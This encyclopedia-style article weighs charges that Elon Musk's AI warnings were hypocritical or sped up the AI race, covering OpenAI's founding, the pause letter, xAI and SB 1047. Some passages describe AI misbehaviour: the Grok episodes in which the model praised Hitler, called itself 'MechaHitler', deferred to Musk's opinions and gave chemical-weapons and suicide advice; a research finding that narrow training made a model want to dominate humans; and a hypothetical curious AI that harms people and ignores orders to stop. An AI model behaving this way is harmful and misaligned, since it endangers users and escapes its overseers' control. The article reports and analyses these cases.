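# Criticism of Elon Musk's AI warnings as hypocritical or as speeding up the AI race

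## Musk's warnings and the founding of OpenAI, 2014 to 2018

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned since 2014 that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently end human control of the future. Researchers call such a danger an existential risk. Since then he has also co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, founded a second AI company, xAI, and built some of the largest AI data centres in the world. His critics include AI safety researchers, who work to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe and mostly share his stated worry; AI ethics scholars, who study present harms such as bias and mostly regard talk of extinction as a distraction; and some of his commercial rivals. They make three different complaints, which are often all called "hypocrisy" but need different evidence.

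The acceleration charge is that Musk's companies brought dangerous AI closer than it would otherwise have been. To support it, a critic has to compare what happened with what would have happened without those companies. Musk's motives are irrelevant to this charge. The rivalry charge is that his warnings, lawsuits and calls for regulation serve to slow his competitors. The relevant evidence is whether he warns more loudly when he is behind and whether the rules he asks for would also bind him. The practice charge is that xAI does not take the precautions that Musk's own warnings imply. This charge is the easiest to check, because critics can see whether an AI company publishes safety tests, but it can't apply before 2023, when xAI began.

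Much of the argument about 2014 to 2018 is over whether Musk was hypocritical or mistaken. He would be a hypocrite if he said that AI might kill everyone without believing it or, more mildly, if he believed it and acted as if he didn't. If he believed it and started a laboratory to reduce the danger but ended up increasing it, he would have made a mistake, possibly an enormous one, while still acting on his own warning. Unusually for an argument about motives, private emails are available as evidence.

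### The warnings

In October 2014 Musk told an audience of MIT students that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that a national or international body should oversee it. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes him comparing AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control a demon with a pentagram and holy water. Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* reports that he was responding to a question about whether he planned to enter the field himself. Fourteen months later he became co-chairman of OpenAI, a new AI laboratory.

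On 15 July 2017 Musk repeated his warning at a meeting of US state governors and argued that companies wouldn't slow down by themselves. He said they have to race because if a competitor is building AI and you aren't, "they will crush you" (*Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*). He said shareholders also demand to know why the company isn't developing AI faster (Fortune, 2017). He proposed a regulator with the power to make every team pause until the regulator was satisfied that it was safe to continue. The public broadcaster KQED reported him saying that it would be too late to wait for something to go wrong first. That September he posted that competition between countries for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3" (Gajanan, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*, 2017).

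An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to build the most capable AI first. It raises the risk because safety work takes time. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay critical of the laboratory, argues that making an AI capable is probably easier than making it reliably pursue what its makers want, so anything that hurries a team leaves less time for the harder part. People may have years to correct their mistakes if AI improves gradually, but they get only one attempt if a system can cross a threshold and then improve itself faster than anyone can follow (a "fast takeoff").

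If every company must race or go under, as in Musk's version, one company that stops on its own achieves very little. It is then consistent to run a laboratory at full speed while asking governments to slow everyone down, a point his critics sometimes miss. This is the most charitable reading of what he did next.

### How OpenAI began

Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that then led the field, in January 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

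The idea was at least as much Altman's as Musk's, and from the first email it was an argument for entering a race. Altman's fuller plan, sent in June, made safety "a first-class requirement" and gave the technology to a foundation. It also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, which Altman suggested holding back until the laboratory was under way and was willing to send without Musk's name. Musk answered "Agree on all". The exchange is awkward for Musk, who says regulation is urgent, but it is weak evidence for the rivalry charge, because the two men were putting their own launch ahead of asking for rules, not asking for rules that would bind only Google.

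Musk brought money and fame to OpenAI, and he put pressure on his co-founders. When one of them, Greg Brockman, drafted the announcement in November 2015, Musk told him to use a much bigger number than $100 million to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. Musk said they should announce $1 billion and that he would cover whatever nobody else provided. OpenAI launched on 11 December as a nonprofit that promised to spread AI as widely as was safely possible, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). Its prize recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher at Google.

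OpenAI was in a bidding war with DeepMind before it had produced any significant research. Its emails from launch day are mostly about keeping researchers. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and he asked to raise each researcher's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain. Two months later he told Brockman to raise pay further, because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

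Accounts differ on how much Musk gave. TechRadar's *Elon Musk might be right about OpenAI* puts the total at $44 million "by Musk's count". Others put it at $38 million, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Either sum is less than a twentieth of the $1 billion announced, and far less than the billions Microsoft later invested.

### The fight over control

Most of what the public knows about Musk's break with OpenAI comes from emails that OpenAI (2024) published as *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing the company. OpenAI chose and redacted the messages and wrote the headings, so the collection is one party's evidence. The words in the emails are still Musk's own, and some passages make him look better than the headings do.

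By June 2017 Sutskever was reporting that the size of a laboratory's computers now decided whether it could compete at all. Musk responded by looking for the cheapest way "to ensure compute power is not a constraint". On 12 July Sutskever wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work) might need less than $10 billion of hardware. He asked to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. Brockman met Musk the next day and noted that Musk had said to "do what we need to do" about the processors, and that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Two days later Musk spoke to the governors and asked for regulators who could make everyone pause.

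On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions, commenting that it was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company starting in 2018. The two men were thus privately treating the race between nations as a reason to raise money faster before Musk warned the public about it in September.

The negotiation over that company lasted about six weeks. In messages of 4 September, the day of the World War III post, Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, discussed his demand for 50 to 60 per cent of the shares, which sounded "fairly non-negotiable". OpenAI is the only source for the claim that Musk said on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI's summary leaves out the words that follow, "but this will change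 quickly". He described a board that might grow to sixteen people and leave him with a quarter of the influence.

Under his proposal, Musk could appoint four of the first seven directors, and adding a director required the consent of all but one of those already serving. His appointees could therefore have kept the board from growing and blocked the dilution of control he was promising. His co-founders' appointees could also have blocked new directors, but only Musk had a majority that a larger board would dilute.

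Sutskever and Brockman had come close to accepting. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said he had told them he didn't want that control, but the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They feared it too, they wrote, so it made no sense to build a company "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied within nine minutes that this was the final straw. He told them to either do something on their own or commit to the nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed.

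Their objection matters more than the dispute over shares. Musk's whole case for OpenAI was that nobody should control this technology alone, and two people who agreed with that case concluded that he would probably not give up control himself. In the same letter, they offered to give up their own equity to keep working with him. They were guessing at his future intentions and may have been wrong, but they had just spent weeks watching him negotiate.

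On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed immediate and dramatic action. Brockman replied that it should expand, but also do more work on safety: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, but the team refused. He resigned as co-chairman in February, and at a farewell meeting he urged the staff to try to raise billions a year. That December he put the chance of OpenAI staying relevant at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. In these messages Musk complained that OpenAI was underfunded and too slow, never that it was moving too fast.

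### The charge from people who shared his fear

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which asked readers to imagine two developers, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test his system for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and he would win a fair race because skipping the tests saves years. The hope had always been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. Alexander argued that Dr. Good would lose this advantage if he published his work, and that the most careless developer would then determine how fast AI was built.

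Alexander acknowledged that his argument depended on AI improving suddenly and being hard to control. If it improved slowly and people could easily control it, spreading it widely would be a sensible guard against monopoly. But Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Alexander argued that, if so, sharing it openly would be like publishing the plans for nuclear weapons.

Musk knew about the objection almost at once. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers sent him a link to the essay and suggested that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever answered that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine "to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. That answers the objection about openness, and OpenAI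 did later keep the inner workings of its strongest models secret. But neither man addressed in this exchange whether a well-funded new competitor would make other AI developers hurry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, made that second complaint his main one. He wrote on Twitter in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by wrecking a "nascent spirit of cooperation", and that nothing else its founders had done mattered by comparison. He returned to the subject after ChatGPT came out, in a remark that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces without a date. He said that a conference on averting an AI disaster had led to OpenAI, and that its founders had worried about secret elites getting AI when the actual problem was that "nobody knows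 how to build the thing". Musk's emails fit this diagnosis rather well, since the prospect of DeepMind winning was causing him "extreme mental stress" in February 2016.

Yudkowsky's tweet started a debate on the forum LessWrong, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, where one participant asked what cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have destroyed. Another replied that there were now two leading laboratories instead of one, which made coordination harder. This participant added that OpenAI had shown investors and newcomers where to put their money by publishing the methods behind its GPT language models and the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and computing power. The participant conceded that all this would presumably have happened eventually, but wrote that "OpenAI made it happen faster."

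In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, from early 2023, Alexander wrote that people worried about AI had planned to let DeepMind go slowly and get everything right, and then Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Each advance, in Alexander's phrase, burned timeline, meaning it used up years that researchers needed to learn how to control such systems. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, leaving researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted. A group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023, so founders or staff of the 2015 nonprofit have started three of the main American AI companies, including OpenAI itself. Musk conceded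 in July 2026 that OpenAI had sped up the race.

### What would have happened without OpenAI

The claim that OpenAI's launch ended cooperation is the weakest part of the criticism. Alexander gave conflicting accounts of this in his two essays. In 2015 he reported, from conversations with people in the field, that competition was already heating up and that careless teams were advancing faster than anyone had expected. He wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who had seen this. By 2023 he remembered that there had been a plan to avoid a race and that Musk had ended it. The 2015 essay is better evidence of conditions that December, because he wrote it within a week of the launch, and it describes a race already under way. One LessWrong participant doubted that cooperation would have survived the next six years anyway, and none of the critics there could identify an agreement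 that the launch broke.

Google already had enough money and computing power. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that one of its research groups, Google Brain, had about 100,000 graphics processors, compared with 600 at OpenAI. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind spent about $250 million a year, excluding computing, while its parent company had roughly $20 billion in net income. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design underlying the GPT models, and by 2021 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, that it had not opened to the public. The resources and technology needed for ChatGPT would have existed without OpenAI, but OpenAI gave Google the reason it had lacked to hurry them into a product.

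Alexander's observation that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of GPT bears on this too, and not quite as he meant it. He used it to show that OpenAI had burned time without gaining a lasting lead. But companies don't build such models in a few months from nothing, so several of them must have been close already. (Some were close because they had read OpenAI's papers, which pulls the other way.)

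An early start may also have helped. One LessWrong participant pointed out that OpenAI had far less money than DeepMind. If simply enlarging a language model leads to AGI, and DeepMind had discovered this first, less time would have passed between the first warning and AGI itself. Alexander considered arguments like this in 2023 and distrusted them, because they only work if companies that hurry now become careful later.

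Musk had left almost five years before ChatGPT appeared, and he had predicted that OpenAI would fail. Altman might well have started a laboratory without him, though it would probably have been smaller and less likely to recruit Sutskever from Google. A weaker form of the acceleration charge still holds, because OpenAI very likely brought the commercial race forward and added strong competitors to it, though it did not start the race. No one knows how far forward OpenAI brought it. The twelve-year shift on Metaculus does not measure this, since forecasters who try a new chatbot learn how advanced the technology already was as well as how fast it is moving.

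### The Google defence

Musk replies that a Google monopoly would have been worse. He repeated this argument when he testified in April 2026. Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google* reports that he traced OpenAI to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said did not take AI safety seriously and called him "a speciesist for being pro-human". When OpenAI launched in 2015, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Altman added that if one of them went wrong, the others could restrain it.

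Musk's fear of AI seems sincere. He expressed it in private to people he had no need to impress, and he acted on it through a nonprofit that paid him nothing. The charge that he was motivated by rivalry therefore doesn't fit his early warnings well. It fits better from the autumn of 2017, when he asked for a majority of the shares and then for a merger with Tesla.

Alexander argued in 2015 that Google ruling the world would be bad but human extinction would be incomparably worse, so it made no sense to increase the risk of extinction to guard against Google. Musk could reply that a careless monopolist might also cause extinction. That would justify founding OpenAI only if competition made Google more careful, and he told the governors in 2017 that competition does the opposite. The two positions are compatible only if a regulator restrains everyone, and Musk had started OpenAI without one.

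By early 2018, Musk also had doubts about OpenAI's design. Andrej Karpathy warned him that a lab that couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research might be "making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and said Karpathy was "exactly right". He urged them to solve the problem by using Tesla's money to compete with Google.

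## The pause letter, the launch of xAI and the rivalry with OpenAI, 2023 to early 2025

When Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he expected it to fail. By March 2023 it had ChatGPT, billions of dollars from Microsoft and GPT-4, then the most capable language model in the world, while Musk had nothing comparable. That month he set up a competitor, xAI, without announcing it, and then signed a public letter asking every laboratory to pause training models stronger than GPT-4. The charge that rivalry with OpenAI motivated his warnings rests mostly on those two acts.

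### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

Musk was looking for staff before the pause letter came out. In February 2023 The Information reported that he had approached researchers about a laboratory to rival OpenAI, according to Gulf News' *Musk incorporates X.AI, suggesting plans for OpenAI rival*. He incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March without announcing it. Thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In April reporters learned that Musk had bought about 10,000 graphics processors for an AI project at Twitter, which he had owned since the previous autumn. iPhone in Canada's *Elon Musk Purchases 10,000 GPUs for AI Project at Twitter, Says Report* (2023) put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars. The Nevada filing became known on 14 April, and Musk announced xAI on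 12 July.

The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They described an "out-of-control race" and wrote that decisions about it "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter was not Musk's alone, but his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

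Spinellis made the first charge of hypocrisy on 30 March, without relying on any knowledge of xAI. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* pointed out that a limit set exactly at GPT-4 would stop OpenAI from advancing while everyone else, including companies whose staff had signed the letter, caught up. In May the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman applied the point to Musk, who he said was "trying to hire a whole team" while signing (Teslarati, 2023). The investor Vinod Khosla suggested that the call could be a ploy to catch up, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk's call to slow AI development is likely a ploy* (2023). OpenAI made the same accusation in court in April 2025, claiming that Musk had backed the pause "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up" (quoted in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to ‘take down’ AI rival*). Hoffman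 and Khosla had both invested in OpenAI, so they and the company all had a stake in the dispute.

Critics can prove from the dates that Musk was building a competitor when he signed the letter, and that he hid this from people who might have read his signature differently had they known. They can also show that he was asking for a rule that would not have restricted him. xAI had no model to stop training, and its first, Grok, released in November 2023, was weaker than GPT-4.

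It is much harder to show that he signed in order to catch up. A six-month pause would not have been nearly long enough, since xAI didn't release a model close to the best until February 2025, almost two years after the letter. OpenAI would also have lost little, at least at first, because Altman said in April 2023 that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. In 2017, when he was still at OpenAI, Musk had also asked for a regulator with the power to make everyone pause. That request doesn't clear him completely, because OpenAI was then far behind Google. But Musk has been behind some competitor for nearly as long as he has been issuing warnings, so the fact that he warns when he is behind is very weak evidence of his motive.

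Musk's secrecy about xAI is harder to excuse. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he hadn't disclosed the company, and Musk answered that the pause letter was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. That is true, but anyone who signs a public warning against unaccountable tech leaders lends it his credibility, and readers would have wanted to know that Musk was hiring for xAI.

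His better defence dates from July 2023, when he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. That left being "a spectator or a participant", and a spectator can't do much about the outcome. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) also quotes him as saying that he did not want a "unipolar world" in which one company dominates AI. He had used the same argument for founding OpenAI, but with Google as the company he feared would dominate. The argument was weaker in 2023 because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing at the front, whereas DeepMind had a clear lead in 2015.

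### The ethics scholars' objection

To support its claim that AI poses "profound risks", the letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. In their reply of 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed these proposals. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes that phrase.

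A warning that AI could end civilisation can also advertise it, because buyers and investors who hear the warning also hear that the product is immensely powerful. Bender wrote on Twitter that the letter's more dramatic questions were "unhinged" hype, "helping those building this stuff sell it". In a passage of the joint reply that Axbom (2023) reproduces, the four scholars wrote that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to trust a chatbot's output and to treat the machine as the one responsible, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They also rejected the idea of a race that nobody can leave, arguing that companies choose to build ever larger models because they expect a profit, and could choose otherwise. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter set out a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute that Musk's foundation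 had helped to fund (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Musk provided a good example for this theory in October 2024. At an investment conference in Riyadh, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent and predicted that it would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, noted that xAI was then reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of about $40 billion, up from $24 billion earlier that year. Such warnings may well help a company raise money, but the theory does not easily explain why Musk issued them for nine years before he had a chatbot to sell.

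Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later offered a broader explanation. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argued that these movements share the hope that technology will remake humanity and fill space with trillions of future people. People who hold this view see superhuman AI as the quickest way to that future and, if it goes wrong, the surest way to lose it, so they can both want to build it and be terrified of it. Torres counted Musk among them. Musk had called a book on longtermism, the view that the far future should be our main moral concern, "a close match for my philosophy", and his company Neuralink aims to merge brains with AI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website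 of Gebru's institute DAIR, summarises the resulting complaint that those trying to build superhuman AI harm marginalised groups and centralise power while using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

If Torres is right, Musk isn't a hypocrite, because his warnings and his company follow from the same beliefs, and the problem is the beliefs themselves. But the evidence that these beliefs led him to found xAI is thin, consisting largely of approving posts and a mission statement. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the TESCREAL label explains anything and objects that it treats quite different philosophies as a single movement.

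The ethics scholars think Musk does harm by repeating his warnings at all, whereas the AI safety researchers believe the warnings and are alarmed that he is building the technology anyway. He could not satisfy both groups, because if he stopped warning and kept building, he would meet one of the scholars' objections but horrify the safety researchers. The scholars' confidence in 2023 that "human-competitive intelligence" was imaginary now looks mistaken, but their points about labour, synthetic media and concentrated power never depended on it. Both groups would agree that nothing forced Musk to start another company.

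### The "maximally curious" AI

Entering the race could still make sense if Musk knew how to build a safer AI than his competitors. In July 2023, he said he planned to make xAI's system "maximally curious" and "truth-seeking". He thought an AI that wanted to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming a morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that a system trained to be good would contain its own opposite, which internet users call the Waluigi effect.

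Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's launch in 2015, replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the spirit of the plan but thought it would be disastrous if it worked. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies." He argued that an AI interested in people would have no particular reason to keep them happy. It might make half of them suffer as a control group, or learn what it wanted from a few thousand dissections and study the rest in simulation. Once it had learned enough about human flourishing, it would move on to something else.

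Alexander's second objection was that nobody could build such an AI on purpose. Developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose xAI rewards its system for acting curious, and the system searches for lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that most reliably by emptying the solar system. Alexander acknowledged that every company has this problem, but he thought xAI had chosen a harder version of it. Developers can spend years testing an obedient AI on ordinary office work before it becomes dangerous, and they can tell it to stop. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and then change his mind, but an AI that was curious from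 the start would have no reason to listen.

Alexander was less persuasive about the Waluigi effect. He argued that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and it had never flipped into praising Hitler. But in early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model just on insecure computer code could make it express admiration for Nazis and a wish to dominate humans. This is close enough to the reversal Musk described, though not quite the same, that his worry deserved more respect. It doesn't justify his plan, because a curious AI could flip too, as Alexander also pointed out.

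Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reached the same two conclusions in 2025. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it care about truth, and that an AI that cared about truth above everything would have better uses for the resources that keep people alive. They thought Grok's public failures that year had already confirmed the first point. Another worry is that the plan reassures people. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, describes a friend of the writer who admired Musk and had concluded that extinction was no longer a problem, because xAI would win the race with a curious superintelligence.

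Musk called the idea "the best thing I can come up with", which is modest and probably sincere. But he was using it to justify adding a new competitor to a race he considered deadly, and sincerity isn't enough to justify that.

### The lawsuit, Colossus and the bid for OpenAI

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco court, claiming they had broken a "Founding Agreement" to develop AGI as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit and to share it openly. He asked the court to make OpenAI open its research to the public and to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers called the agreement "a fiction Musk has conjured" and described him as a former backer who wanted to use someone else's work to catch up. He withdrew the suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. In November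 he added xAI as a plaintiff, which made his business rivalry with OpenAI part of the case.

Musk's demand for openness fits poorly with his warnings about AI, and in 2016 he had privately agreed that OpenAI could share less as it came closer to AGI. The demand fits better with the charge that he was acting out of rivalry, since xAI would have been among the first to benefit. He did apply the principle to his own company to some extent, as xAI published the weights of Grok-1 (the numbers that make up the trained model) less than three weeks after he sued OpenAI.

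Musk was less consistent about profit. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated duty to consider the public good as well as its shareholders. By May 2024, while Musk's first suit accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission for money, xAI had given up that status. The change drew so little notice that OpenAI (2025) still described xAI as a public-benefit corporation in its counterclaim eleven months later. The status imposes few enforceable duties, so dropping it probably changed little about xAI's behavior. Musk could also say that his real grievance was that OpenAI had taken charitable donations, which xAI had never done. Still, he had removed his company's only formal commitment to the public.

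Meanwhile xAI built Colossus, a Memphis data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in 122 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in autumn 2024 that such a project would normally take about four years, mostly for planning. By the end of that year xAI had raised more than $12 billion. This rapid growth matters more to the charge that Musk sped up the AI race than anything he signed or said. A latecomer that builds this quickly puts pressure on every competitor's schedule, but it is unclear how much xAI changed their plans, because OpenAI, Google and Meta were already spending heavily on data centres.

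On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. He said it was time for the company to return to being the "open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was" (The Verge, *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk*). The letter of intent set a deadline of 10 May (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*). Altman jokingly offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of the sum, and Musk called him a swindler. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid.

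OpenAI later called Musk's offer a "sham bid", and it could plausibly have made OpenAI's conversion to an ordinary for-profit company more expensive even if he never bought anything. To convert, OpenAI had to pay its nonprofit parent a fair price for giving up control, and a large outside offer made a low price harder to justify. A higher price would have been bad for OpenAI's investors but good for the charity, and Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped trying to sell the charity's assets. The offer is harder to reconcile with Musk's warning against a single dominant AI company, because he would have controlled both xAI and OpenAI if it had succeeded. Hoffman told Jones (2025), in *Reid Hoffman*, that Musk had a "complete lack of credibility" because he was resisting OpenAI's conversion while "accelerating his own efforts" at a for-profit rival.

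### Support for California's SB 1047

The best evidence against the rivalry charge in these years is a post from 26 August 2024, in which Musk wrote that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

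Economists call an act a costly signal if someone who didn't hold the belief behind it would have too much to lose by performing it. Signing the pause letter was not a costly signal, because xAI had nothing to pause. Endorsing SB 1047 put more at risk, because the bill would have covered xAI's next large models. Musk brought Colossus online about a week after his post endorsing the bill, and 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in roughly a month. Building in Tennessee would not have exempted xAI, because the bill applied to companies that did business in California. xAI was also worse prepared than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because, unlike them, it had not yet published a written safety framework.

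Khosla's reading of the pause letter only partly explains Musk's support for SB 1047. Musk was still behind, so he stood to gain from anything that slowed the leaders, and OpenAI had come out against the bill only five days earlier, which gave him a chance to embarrass it. But the bill would have applied to xAI as well as its rivals and been hardest on the least prepared company, so it was a poor way for xAI to gain an advantage. The more serious doubt is how much Musk sacrificed by supporting it. He posted late in the bill's passage, which took less effort than a lobbying campaign, and xAI never had to comply because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

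## xAI's safety record, 2025 and 2026

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, xAI was mostly free to choose its own precautions. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had joined other laboratories in committing to disclose what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks. Critics of its safety practices say it did much less than it promised, and less than its main American competitors.

### Grok in July 2025

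At about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July 2025, an xAI engineer accidentally changed the live code behind Grok's account on X, and the account started receiving a system prompt that xAI had shelved. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. xAI later explained that the shelved prompt included instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of whatever post it was answering.

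*MechaHitler*, a reconstruction by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on existential risk, describes how users found that Grok would praise Hitler, deny the Holocaust and write violent sexual fantasies about a left-wing commentator. They shared the worst replies, which led more people to try it. Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI turned off Grok's written replies at 3:13 p.m. the next day, more than sixteen hours after the change, and still didn't know that the change had happened.

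xAI blamed the shelved prompt, but many people blamed a different instruction, publicly added just before, that told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Which one was at fault matters less than it seems, because both came from months of trying to make Grok less "woke" by rewriting its instructions, which is much cheaper than retraining it. In February xAI had tried to suppress claims that Musk spread misinformation. In May, after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in answers to questions about baseball, xAI promised to monitor it around the clock, but nobody monitoring it in July noticed the change.

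Musk fairly described Grok as having been "too compliant to user prompts", but xAI's own instructions had made it that way. The company apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced".

xAI released Grok 4, its new frontier model, on 9 July without a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that leading laboratories usually publish with a model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes two faults that xAI found after the release. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and came back with "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said and agreed with him. xAI changed the prompts again and published the changes.

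Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible". He objected to the missing system card, to the model's advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and to a companion mode that he thought would make users emotionally dependent. He said he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, and he praised xAI's scientists and engineers. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least tested for dangers and documented what they found.

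Both men's employers compete with xAI, but anyone could check their main complaint. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. Marks had asked which tests xAI ran, whether it ran them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Hendrycks did not answer any of these questions in his reply.

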